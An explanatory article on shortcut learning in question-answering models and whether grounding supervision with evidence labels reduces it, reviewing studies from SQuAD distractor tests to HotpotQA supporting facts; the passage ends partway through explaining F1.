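# Spurious correlations in question answering, and whether training models on the evidence reduces them

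## What shortcuts and grounding supervision are

Question answering is the task of answering a question from accompanying material, such as a passage of text, a photograph, a scanned page or a video. Models learn to do this from large collections of questions with known answers, and they can also learn patterns in those collections. Most questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow", for example, so a model can get them right without using the picture. Grounding supervision is one proposed remedy. Researchers mark the evidence in the input, perhaps by selecting a sentence in the passage or drawing a box around an object, and train the model to find it as well as to answer correctly. This is meant to make the model answer from the evidence, but the model may instead learn to locate the evidence and still answer as before. A single accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish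 these two outcomes.

### A shortcut in text and a shortcut in images

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data that predicts the answer but is not the reason the answer is right. A shortcut is a way of answering that uses a spurious correlation and fails when that correlation no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or different conditions, so a rule that kept working everywhere would not count as one.

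*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The question, about a paragraph on faults in rock, asks what helps to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. The sentence containing the answer, "the key bed", repeats most of the question's words. A model that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question will find the right one without understanding any geology. But shared wording doesn't make an answer right, and researchers have misled such models by adding a sentence with similar words and different facts.

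The usual example for images is the colour of bananas. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, pointed out that when most bananas in the data are yellow, it is much easier for a model to link the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to "yellow" than to find the banana and assess its colour. Such a model answers "yellow" even when the banana is green, because it is using the answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs for a given type of question, regardless of the text or image.

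The banana example is somewhat out of date for recent models. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects, making strawberries blue for instance, and asked three models of about seven billion parameters what colour "this" object was. The models answered correctly 82 to 84% of the time, compared with 82 to 87% for objects in their normal colours. When asked what colour *most* strawberries are while shown a blue one, the same models were right 38 to 47% of the time. They were making the opposite mistake, because the picture overrode what they had learned about strawberries. The crude colour shortcut had weakened by then, at least in these models, but detecting subtler shortcuts requires subtler tests.

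### Why training on right answers rewards both

Ordinary training compares the model's answer with the correct one and adjusts the model to reduce the average error. It checks only the answer, so a correct answer counts the same however the model reached it.

A model can lower its training penalty by learning the prior alone. Suppose 80% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and 20% are green, and the model assigns a probability to each colour. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that starts at fifty-fifty has a penalty of 0.69 per question. If it learns to assign 0.8 to yellow whatever the picture shows, its average penalty drops to 0.50 without any use of the image. The penalty is then 0.22 for each yellow banana and 1.61 for each green one. Most of the remaining incentive to use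 the image comes from the green bananas, which make up only a fifth of the examples.

Word matching is a similar shortcut. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), an older reading model called BiDAF, trained only on challenging questions, learned to connect "graduate" with a passage about someone receiving a master's degree. When shortcut questions made up more than 70% of its training data, it learned only that the answer to a "when" question is a date. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) review evidence that reading models pick up shortcuts in the first few training iterations, and that these shortcuts affect what they learn afterwards.

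The usual test doesn't expose the problem either, because developers normally split one collection at random into training and test questions, so the test has the same share of yellow bananas as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that had to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture. The network learned the positions and did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved.

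The difficulty persists with newer training methods. Many multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images or video, now learn partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces several responses to a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this training on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a plain grey canvas. When tested with the real diagrams, a three-billion-parameter model still showed 52% of the improvement that training on real diagrams gave, and a seven-billion-parameter model showed 78%. Much of what looks like an improvement in visual ability can evidently come from training without visual information.

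### The reasoning behind grounding supervision

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attend to Evidence* that an answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it, which is the ambiguity grounding supervision is meant to remove. A model may answer correctly because it used the relevant part of the image, relied on a prior, or got lucky. It may answer incorrectly because it looked in the wrong place, or because it found the right place and reasoned badly. A reward for the final answer treats all correct answers alike. If the training data also record where the evidence is, training can favour responses based on that evidence.

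In text, the label is usually a rationale, the part of the text that a model or a person selects as the reason for an answer. In images, it is usually a bounding box, a rectangle that marks a region of an image or page. The coordinates of two opposite corners define the box, and many current models output these four numbers as ordinary text.

This reasoning has a gap. The label trains the model where to point or attend, but the answer improves for the intended reason only if it depends on what is there. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes work suggesting that grounding makes models more accurate by committing them to specific locations, and later work that found no causal link between grounding objectives and fewer invented objects. How much the gap matters depends on how a method connects the evidence to the answer.

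### Forms of supervision, and whether they force the answer through the evidence

The strictest design splits the model into a selector, which picks out some sentences or words, and a predictor, which answers from that selection with the rest of the passage masked. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested models of this kind in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* Some learned what to select from human rationales, and others only from whether the final answer was right. The predictor can't use unselected text, but it can still rely on which answers are likely given the question alone. A selector that works by word matching can also pick the wrong sentence.

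Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the evidence as a second task. An ordinary model reads the whole passage, then one output gives the answer and another, built on the same internal representation, marks the rationale. Training penalizes errors in both. Learning to find the evidence is meant to shape the shared representation in a way that helps the model answer, but nothing requires the answer to depend on the marked rationale, so this method only encourages the model to use the evidence.

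Some methods instead align the model's attention or gradients with human labels. Attention is a set of weights that set how much the model draws on each part of its input. A gradient here measures how much an answer's score would change if an image region changed slightly. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two gradient methods from 2019, HINT and SCR. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of regions by influence differs from a ranking based on where people looked. SCR penalises the model when a region that people consider unimportant influences the right answer more than an important region does.

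A current version by Hu and colleagues uses attention. It converts each evidence box into a smooth distribution of weight over the image, highest at the centre of the box, and adds a little uniform weight so that attention to the background is not ruled out entirely. During reinforcement learning, it penalises the mismatch between this target and the model's attention, but only for responses with the right answer, because the attention in a wrong response is a poor target for reinforcement. Average benchmark scores were 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with the same training without the penalty. However, the method measures only how attention is spread within the image, not how much goes to the image rather than the text, so a model could match the target perfectly and still take its answer from the wording of the question.

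Alignment of this sort has a further weakness. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, observe that models can attend to the relevant region and then fail to use it in their reasoning. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to targeting the response's dependence on the visual evidence. It masks that evidence, finds the words of the response whose predictions shift, and rewards correct responses that attend to the image more at those words than elsewhere.

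Another family asks the model to write down boxes as it reasons and rewards it for accurate ones. In *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) the total reward is

R = ωR<sub>acc</sub> + (1 − ω)R<sub>IoU</sub>,

where R<sub>acc</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, R<sub>IoU</sub> scores the boxes from 0 to 1, and ω sets the balance. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) presents a similar reward whose box term counts both missed regions and superfluous boxes, so that a model gains nothing by covering the image with guesses. Because the two terms simply add up, a model that draws a perfect box and then answers from the prior collects the full reward whenever the prior is right. This again is encouragement.

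Cropping the marked region is stricter only if the model sees nothing but the crop. In *Ground-R1* (2025), the model proposes a box, a program enlarges that region, and the model answers from the enlarged crop together with the original image, so it can still rely on the whole picture and on its prior.

The last approach drops the labels and changes the questions. If a training question can't be answered without the evidence, the model has to use the evidence to earn the reward for a correct answer. Ye and colleagues generated scenes of labelled points on coordinate axes and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, without naming the point. They paired each scene with another that had the same question but one changed fact. In one pair, the point K8 moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6. Without the image, the starting model answered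 about 0.3% of the training questions correctly. After 100 steps of training with a standard reward for correctness and format, its accuracy on new scenes, more crowded than any in training, rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. The skill also carried over to grounding tasks built separately. However, requiring the evidence during training doesn't guarantee that the model will use it on questions whose answers it can guess.

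Such control is easy with artificial scenes. Researchers using existing questions have to filter them, and the choice of filter matters. *See2Think* (2026) has one model describe the image and another answer five times from the description alone, then removes any question answered correctly at least three times. This would probably remove a question about the color of a green banana, since "green" fits in a caption, even though the answer depends entirely on the image. The filter therefore selects questions whose visual evidence is hard to describe, which is somewhat different from selecting questions that need the image.

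### Plausible and faithful grounding

Boxes are usually scored by their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. This overlap score ranges from 0 to 1. Two 100-by-100-pixel squares offset horizontally by 50 pixels share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 together, so their IoU is one third. The same formula works for text, with words or sentences in place of pixels. If a person marks two sentences as the rationale and a model selects those two and one more, the score is two thirds.

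IoU measures agreement with a person, so it measures whether grounding is plausible, meaning that a person would accept the evidence the model points to. Grounding is faithful when the model's answer depends on that evidence. For example, grounding is plausible but not faithful if a model draws an exact box around a yellow banana, with an IoU of 1, but answers "yellow" only because bananas usually are.

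Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement and human labels should play no part in testing faithfulness, because comparing a model's explanation with the evidence people would use measures how convincing the explanation looks. They also doubt that any explanation of a model will be faithful in every case, and prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and which inputs. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks with human rationales, measures agreement with people and faithfulness separately. High IoU, which shows overlap with human rationales, is easy to misread as evidence of faithfulness.

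### Four tests of reliance on a shortcut

A shifted test is a test set that removes or reverses a correlation present in training. For example, it might show green bananas instead of yellow ones. VQA-CP, the dataset from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), changes how often each answer occurs for each type of question. A model that relies on the old correlation loses accuracy on such a test. Higher accuracy does not reliably show that a model uses the evidence, because accuracy can improve for unrelated reasons, as the banana example below shows.

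A missing-input test removes the passage, image or video and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Cadene and colleagues report that a model trained on the questions alone got about 44% right on VQA v2, a widely used set of questions about photographs. Ho and colleagues cite a reading comprehension task on which a question-only model scored 91%, close to the best standard model's 93%. Such a result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given the full input uses it.

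On multiple-choice questions guessing inflates the score, and Ye and colleagues correct for that with

ρ = (a<sub>blind</sub> − c) / (a<sub>image</sub> − c),

where a<sub>blind</sub> and a<sub>image</sub> are accuracy without and with the image and c is the accuracy of chance. The correction can change the picture a good deal. For BLINK, a test of visual perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, the raw ratios of blind to normal accuracy were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. The corrected values were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model they audited kept far more of its real skill on MathVerse when the image was gone.

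An intervention test, the most direct test of faithfulness, alters the evidence a model cites and measures whether its answer changes. If the model has drawn its box around the banana, the tester recolours the banana and asks the question again. In text, the simplest version is deletion. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests that erase the passages a model treats as most relevant, expecting the answer to change, or the least relevant ones, expecting it to stay the same. They note that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently. If a passage gives the same fact twice, deleting one copy may not change the answer, even though the model used that copy.

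The remaining test, a wrong-evidence control, checks the training method more than the finished model. It repeats the training run with random or irrelevant evidence labels to see whether correct labels matter. Shrestha and colleagues made irrelevant labels by inverting the human scores, so that the regions with the lowest human scores counted most. They made random labels by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every region, and in one version they drew new numbers on each pass through the data. If the model improves as much with these labels as with the human ones, the improvement did not come from learning where the evidence is. A method without evidence labels needs a different control, such as the grey-canvas training of Ye and colleagues. On the coordinate scenes, 30 steps of this training produced almost none of the gain that 30 steps with real images had produced.

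### The banana example in numbers

The training set described earlier has 80% yellow and 20% green bananas. The ordinary test has the same mix, while the shifted test has 20% yellow and 80% green.

| How the model answers | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the prior, always "yellow" | 80% | 20% |
| Has lost the prior, guesses evenly | 50% | 50% |
| Looks at the banana, with some errors | about 90% | about 90% |

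Suppose a team adds grounding supervision to the model that always answers "yellow", and its score on the shifted test rises from 20% to 50%. A model that has only lost the prior and now guesses evenly would show the same 30-point gain. The team can detect this with the ordinary test, where the score would have fallen from 80% to 50%.

A model that always answered "green" would score 80% on the shifted test without using an image. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) tried a very similar approach on VQA-CP, drawing answers at random but favouring those that had been rare in training. This got 83% of the yes/no questions right on the shifted test, compared with 43% for a normally trained model. On held-out questions with the same mix of answers as the training data, the random answers scored 55% and the trained model 79%.

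The scores themselves matter as well as the gap between them, since even guessing closes the gap completely. A model that looks at half the bananas, with 90% accuracy, and answers "yellow" for the rest scores 85% on the ordinary test and 55% on the shifted one. Its shifted score is only five points higher than that of the guessing model, which never uses the image. A rise on the shifted test alone therefore does not show that a model uses the image.

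## Reading comprehension with a misleading sentence added

Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of words from the paragraph, which makes the word matching described earlier an easy shortcut. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this shortcut by adding one misleading sentence to each paragraph. In an example from Chen and colleagues, who later reused the test, the question is where Super Bowl 50 took place, the paragraph gives Levi's Stadium, and the added sentence is "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." The right answer is still Levi's Stadium because the added sentence describes a different event, but a model that matches words may well answer "Chicago". This is a shifted test because resemblance to the question no longer identifies the sentence with the answer.

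### How the test works

Jia and Liang's software first changes the question to ask about something else, by swapping nouns and adjectives for their opposites and replacing names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. It then picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and uses about 50 grammatical rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. Paid online workers correct the grammar, and other workers remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer. The main version of the test tries each remaining sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder version picks one of the sentences at random.

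The usual score on SQuAD is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Across sixteen published models, the main version of the test cut the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test counts only the worst of up to five attempts, so an ordinary mistake on any one of them lowers the score. On the milder version, people scored 89.2.

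The wrong answers are more direct evidence of the cause than the drop is. Among the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of failures were answers copied from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. Word matching probably produced many of the right answers too. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where the strongest version of BiDAF withstood the misleading sentence, but in only 21.0% of the cases where it failed.

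Jia and Liang tried the obvious remedy of adding misleading sentences to BiDAF's training data, and its F1 on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the test by moving the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and using different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. The model had apparently replaced one shortcut with another by learning to ignore the last sentence and reject fake answers it had seen before. The main test couldn't reveal this because it used the same kind of misleading sentence as the training data.

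### Measuring each shortcut separately

A misleading sentence exploits several shortcuts at once. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure each one separately. They divide the test questions into those that suit a given shortcut and those that don't, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. To avoid mistaking noise for a difference, they draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and count only the gap between the two ranges of accuracy.

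*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to ten models trained on SQuAD. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy when a shortcut doesn't work, for the models that relied on shortcuts most (BERT-base) and least (a version of ELECTRA-large).

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | BERT-base | ELECTRA-large |
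|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | The answer has a typical length, usually a few words | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Distance from question words | The answer stands close to words from the question | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| First entity of the right type | A "who" question wants the first person named, a "where" question the first place | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Keyword match | The answer shares rare words with the question | 2.2% | 0.2% |
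| Shared words | The answer contains some words from the question | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The figures for answer length are the largest but the hardest to interpret, because long answers are harder to mark out exactly. Mikula and colleagues found that most models had about as much trouble with them as the people who annotated SQuAD did. The answer's distance from the question's words is better evidence of a shortcut, and the "Champ Bowl" sentence exploits it.

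Models also learn very easily to use the answer's position in the paragraph as a shortcut. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models only on questions that three shortcuts could all solve: looking in the first sentence, matching words, and matching the type of answer. They then tested the models on questions that only one of the three could solve. The models did best where looking in the first sentence worked, and this was clear within the first several hundred training steps. Easily learned shortcuts needed fewer counterexamples in training to correct them. For shortcuts that models learned less easily, changing the share of counterexamples was not enough.

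Researchers more often check robustness with an out-of-distribution test, which uses a different dataset of the same task. Štefánik and colleagues asked whether such tests detect reliance on shortcuts. They ranked their ten models by score on each of five other datasets and compared these rankings with the ranking by average reliance on the five shortcuts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, which is built from real search queries. For an ordinary test on held-out SQuAD questions, it was 0.70.

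The reason seems to be that the other datasets contain the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained separate versions of one model, each on a different dataset, the versions trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the version trained on SQuAD. A model can therefore improve on a new dataset by using a shortcut more. Mikula and colleagues observed this with a method meant to reduce reliance on distance from the question's words, which raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points while that reliance grew by 1.1 points. Good results on another dataset are thus weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut, and a test aimed at the shortcut is much more informative.

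### Selecting sentences before answering

Rationale models, described earlier, must select their evidence before answering, which gives them a chance to discard the misleading sentence. Chen and colleagues tested whether this works. They built all their models from BERT so that any differences between them would come from the design.

The full reader used the whole text. VIB and SPECTRA selected parts of it, and learned to do so without evidence labels. VIB samples different selections during training, then keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring sentences or words at test time. SPECTRA selects by solving an optimisation problem with a limit on length. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of VIB and the full reader with evidence labels.

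Besides SQuAD, they used four classification tasks. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, and in MultiRC, whether a proposed answer to a question is right. In the other two, it decides whether a review is positive about a beer's appearance or a hotel's cleanliness. FEVER and MultiRC came with human evidence labels, and for SQuAD the label was the sentence containing the answer. The review models were trained without evidence labels, so the comparison with and without labels covers three of the five datasets.

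The added text was either random words, a random Wikipedia sentence, or a sentence designed to mislead. For FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, the misleading sentence was an altered version of the claim or question, made much as Jia and Liang had made theirs. For reviews, it expressed the opposite opinion about something irrelevant, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. None of this text appeared in training. The performance drop is

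Δ = (1/|D|) Σ [ f(M(x), y) − f(M(A(x)), y) ],

where D is the test set, x the original input, y the right answer, A(x) the input with the sentence added, M the model, and f the score for one question. A second formula gives the attack capture rate, which is how much of the added text ends up in the rationale:

AR = (1/|D|) Σ |x<sub>adv</sub> ∩ (z ⊙ A(x))| / |x<sub>adv</sub>|.

Here x<sub>adv</sub> is the added text and z ⊙ A(x) is the part of the altered input that the selector keeps. For a model that selects whole sentences, each term is 1 if the selector keeps the misleading sentence and 0 if it doesn't, so an AR of 0.4 means that the selector kept it in 40% of cases.

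Adding random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered all the models' scores by only about one or two points, while adding misleading sentences lowered them far more. The next table shows accuracy on the classification tasks before and after adding the misleading sentence, averaged over placing it at the beginning and at the end.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | Beer | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reader | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 93.8 → 59.5 | 99.5 → 79.3 |
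| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 94.0 → 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 → 76.5 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 95.4 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| Full reader with evidence labels | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | none | none |
| VIB with evidence labels | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | none | none |

Chen and colleagues report in summary that selecting models often lost less than 10%, while full readers lost 11 to 27%. The individual results vary more than these ranges. The full reader without labels lost 7.7 points on MultiRC and 34.3 on the beer reviews, and both selecting models did considerably worse than the full reader on the hotel reviews.

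As in the banana example, the scores matter as well as the gap between them. On MultiRC, all five models ended up between 63.0 and 64.0, so the selecting models' small drops mostly reflect their lower starting scores. Selection helped most clearly on the beer reviews, where VIB finished 28.5 points ahead of the full reader, and on FEVER, where it finished 4.7 points ahead.

On SQuAD, the dataset for which Jia and Liang designed the test, selecting part of the text didn't produce better answers under attack. The full reader's F1 fell from 87.2 to 59.1, a drop of 28.1 points. VIB fell from 77.1 to 56.5 and SPECTRA from 65.5 to 45.5. These drops were smaller, at about 20 points, but both models scored below the full reader with and without the added sentence. One likely reason selection didn't help is that Chen and colleagues set the selectors to keep about 70% of the text on SQuAD, compared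 with 40% on FEVER and 10% on the beer reviews, so the selectors were unlikely to exclude the misleading sentence.

### Why evidence labels did not help

Evidence labels increased VIB's drop in score on all three datasets that had them, by 3.6 points on FEVER, 3.2 on MultiRC and 9.4 on SQuAD. Chen and colleagues put the difference at 4 to 10 points. Most of the difference comes from higher scores on the unaltered text. On SQuAD, VIB scored 86.5 with labels and 77.1 without them, but both versions scored 56.5 once the misleading sentence was added. Labels lowered VIB's score under attack by at most 1.2 points, on FEVER, which is too little to say that they made the models answer worse. But they didn't provide the protection that training on evidence is meant to give.

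This is because training with labels made the selector choose the misleading sentence more often. On MultiRC, labels raised the selector's agreement with human rationales from 15.8 to 36.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, but they also raised the rate at which it selected the misleading text from 35.8% to 58.7%. On FEVER, with the misleading sentence at the beginning, the selector trained without labels kept it about 56% of the time, and the one trained with labels about 88%. The model with labels was right 92.4% of the time when it kept the real evidence and excluded the misleading sentence, but this happened in only 11% of cases. When it kept the misleading sentence and excluded the real evidence, it was right 74.1% of the time.

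Chen and colleagues suspect that the selector overfits to the labels. In ordinary passages, the labelled evidence tends to mention the same people and things as the claim, so a selector can match the labels well by keeping sentences that resemble the claim. The misleading sentence also resembles the claim, and training on the labels doesn't teach the selector to distinguish it from the evidence. If they are right, this training taught the selector the same word-matching shortcut that the selector was supposed to remove.

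Selectors also relied on the position of sentences. On SQuAD, the score of VIB without labels fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the misleading sentence came last, but to 40.9 when it came first. This fits Shinoda and colleagues' finding that models readily learn to look at the beginning. The average of the two, 56.5, obscures this difference. A test that only added sentences at the end, as Jia and Liang's main test did, would have made this selector seem almost unaffected.

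The wording of the added sentence also mattered, which explains the poor results on hotel reviews. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences about a car and checked whether VIB selected the adjective. It selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, because these words usually indicate whether a review is positive about cleanliness. It selected "old" or "new" 50% of the time. The selector had learned which words matter in hotel reviews without learning to check what they describe.

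Labelling sentences that are not evidence worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the model for selecting them, a method they call augmented rationale training. On FEVER, this reduced the accuracy that VIB with human labels lost under attack from 8.8 points to 3.9, the largest improvement they report. Accuracy under attack rose from 81.4% to 86.1%, and the model kept the real evidence and excluded the misleading sentence in 64% of cases, up from 11%.

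This is more convincing than Jia and Liang's retraining, because the training sentences were unrelated to the passage and inserted at random positions, while the test sentences imitated the claim. But the improvement was smaller on MultiRC, where the same model's drop only shrank from 5.0 to 4.6 points. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on FEVER and MultiRC, so it is unknown whether it would have helped on SQuAD.

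### When the rationale changes and the answer does not

A misleading sentence can also make a model select the wrong evidence without changing its answer. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for short strings of words that would do this when inserted into a text. In one beer review, adding "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but moved the rationale to words unrelated to the beer's appearance. The search needed full access to the model's internals, and the strings are gibberish that a person would notice, so the results show what can go wrong more than what usually does.

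All five rationale models tested on reviews, FEVER and MultiRC were vulnerable to inserted text. For one model, 57% of the affected beer reviews had rationales consisting of punctuation or other meaningless fragments. Training with human rationales improved the models' selections on ordinary text, but when text was inserted, these models tended to drop the human-marked words and select more of the inserted ones. Training that made the answers more robust did little to make the rationales more robust.

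This is a problem for rationale models because their predictor sees only the rationale. If it still gives the right answer from a few commas, either those commas carry information about the answer or the predictor is guessing well. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how punctuation could come to carry information. Suppose the selector happens to pick a full stop more often from positive reviews than from negative ones. The predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews, and since this improves accuracy, training encourages the selector to keep picking them. The selector has then created a correlation that was not in the reviews.

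Liu and colleagues showed how readily a predictor learns from such material by training one on randomly chosen fragments that made up 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on the full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained very little of the writer's opinion. The first predictor was less accurate on new reviews, which suggests that much of its 95% came from memorisation. Even so, hiding the unselected text doesn't guarantee that the selected text is a reason for the answer.

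### Distracting text in newer language models

The models discussed so far are small by current standards, and most were trained on a single task. Newer language models handle simple cases better. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, a 2026 comparative study, added increasing amounts of irrelevant text around the evidence. Performance stayed comparatively stable when the model only had to copy a single answer from a passage, as in SQuAD, but fell much more on questions that combine several facts. Some datasets label each supporting fact for questions of this second kind.

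Text written to resemble the question is still a serious problem. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write distracting passages for existing questions and filtered out any that helped with the answer. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4% with such a passage, but only to 85.0% with a random document. BERT showed the same pattern, with random sentences doing little harm and imitations doing a lot. However, Gemini lost less than two points on another set, SealQA. On medical questions, *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports a smaller fall, from 35.1% to 24.6%, for a standard language model given an adversarial passage, and attributes such errors to word overlap and reliance on memory.

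A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that the model was matching words. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied added text that shares nothing with the question and offers no rival answer. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, compared with 2.6 for a false statement that the capital is Munich. They traced part of the interference to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Preventing about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of the total) from attending to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, and the models largely kept the benefit of helpful text. This method requires no training on evidence, and its success suggests that some of the damage from distracting text comes from a fault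 in processing rather than a learned shortcut. Jia and Liang's check of where the wrong answers came from still helps tell the two apart.

Simply training models with distracting text also helps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut its language model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%. After training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text, the drop was 10%. Since both the training and the test used irrelevant documents, the model may have learned to ignore that kind of document in particular, which is the problem Jia and Liang warned about.

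*Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) revives the select-then-answer design in a new form. It trains a model to reason about retrieved passages, write out the evidence, and then answer. During training, the model answers three times: from the passages and its reasoning, from the extracted evidence alone, and from everything together. The reward depends on the average quality of the three answers and on the length and format of the response. The evidence has no human labels, so an extract counts as good if it leads to the right answer.

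This largely removes the loss of accuracy that selection caused for Chen and colleagues on ordinary questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers from the extract exactly matched the reference 41.1% of the time on Natural Questions, against 42.0% for answers from the full passages, although the extract was about 38 times shorter. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the extract did slightly better, at 20.5% against 19.2%. These comparisons use ordinary search results, which contain plenty of irrelevant text but no sentence designed to mislead. They show that a model can discard most of a text with little loss of accuracy, but they don't test whether it would discard a misleading sentence.

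In the closest modern counterpart to the test of human labels, Lee and colleagues trained three open models by reinforcement learning on questions with distracting text. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful passage in a marked section of its response, and a second language model judged whether it had found the right passage. This evidence reward gave a better overall average for every model and every type of distraction. During training, it also reduced the share of responses whose reasoning followed the distractor.

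The average covers eleven datasets, many of which test mathematics, tool use or social bias. Only three are mainly about answering questions from supplied text, and their results with the question-like distractors are mixed:

| Model | Reward | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 31.8 | 28.0 | 22.4 |
| | Answer and evidence | 36.7 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Answer only | 26.9 | 47.0 | 34.3 |
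| | Answer and evidence | 22.8 | 45.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Answer only | 40.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 |
| | Answer and evidence | 42.5 | 65.3 | 51.9 |

The evidence reward helped in five of the nine comparisons and hurt in four, with an average gain of about 0.3 points. For the DeepSeek model, the answer-only reward was better on all three datasets. That reward also produced most of the model's improvement, raising its accuracy on MuSiQue from 8.1% before training to 34.3%. Training on misleading text clearly helped this model, but telling it which passage was helpful did not. Like the rewards for accurate boxes described earlier, the evidence reward does not require the model to base its answer on the passage it copies out.

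## Multi-step questions with labelled supporting facts

Most SQuAD questions need only one sentence, so a model that finds the right sentence has nearly found the answer. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced about 113,000 questions meant to be harder by requiring facts from two Wikipedia articles, and labelled the sentences that supply those facts. The labels were meant to teach models the evidence for each answer as well as the answer itself.

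### How HotpotQA uses its labels

Paid online workers saw the opening paragraphs of two articles and wrote a question that needed both. One worker asked for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph about another album names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Wood is the bridge entity, the person or thing that connects the two facts. Other questions compare two things, such as the nationalities of two bands. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, which Yang and colleagues call supporting facts. In the standard version of the task, the model receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight others on similar subjects.

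HotpotQA scores answers by F1, the same measure of word overlap as SQuAD, which combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the correct answer. Recall, R, is the share of the words in the correct answer that the model gave. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

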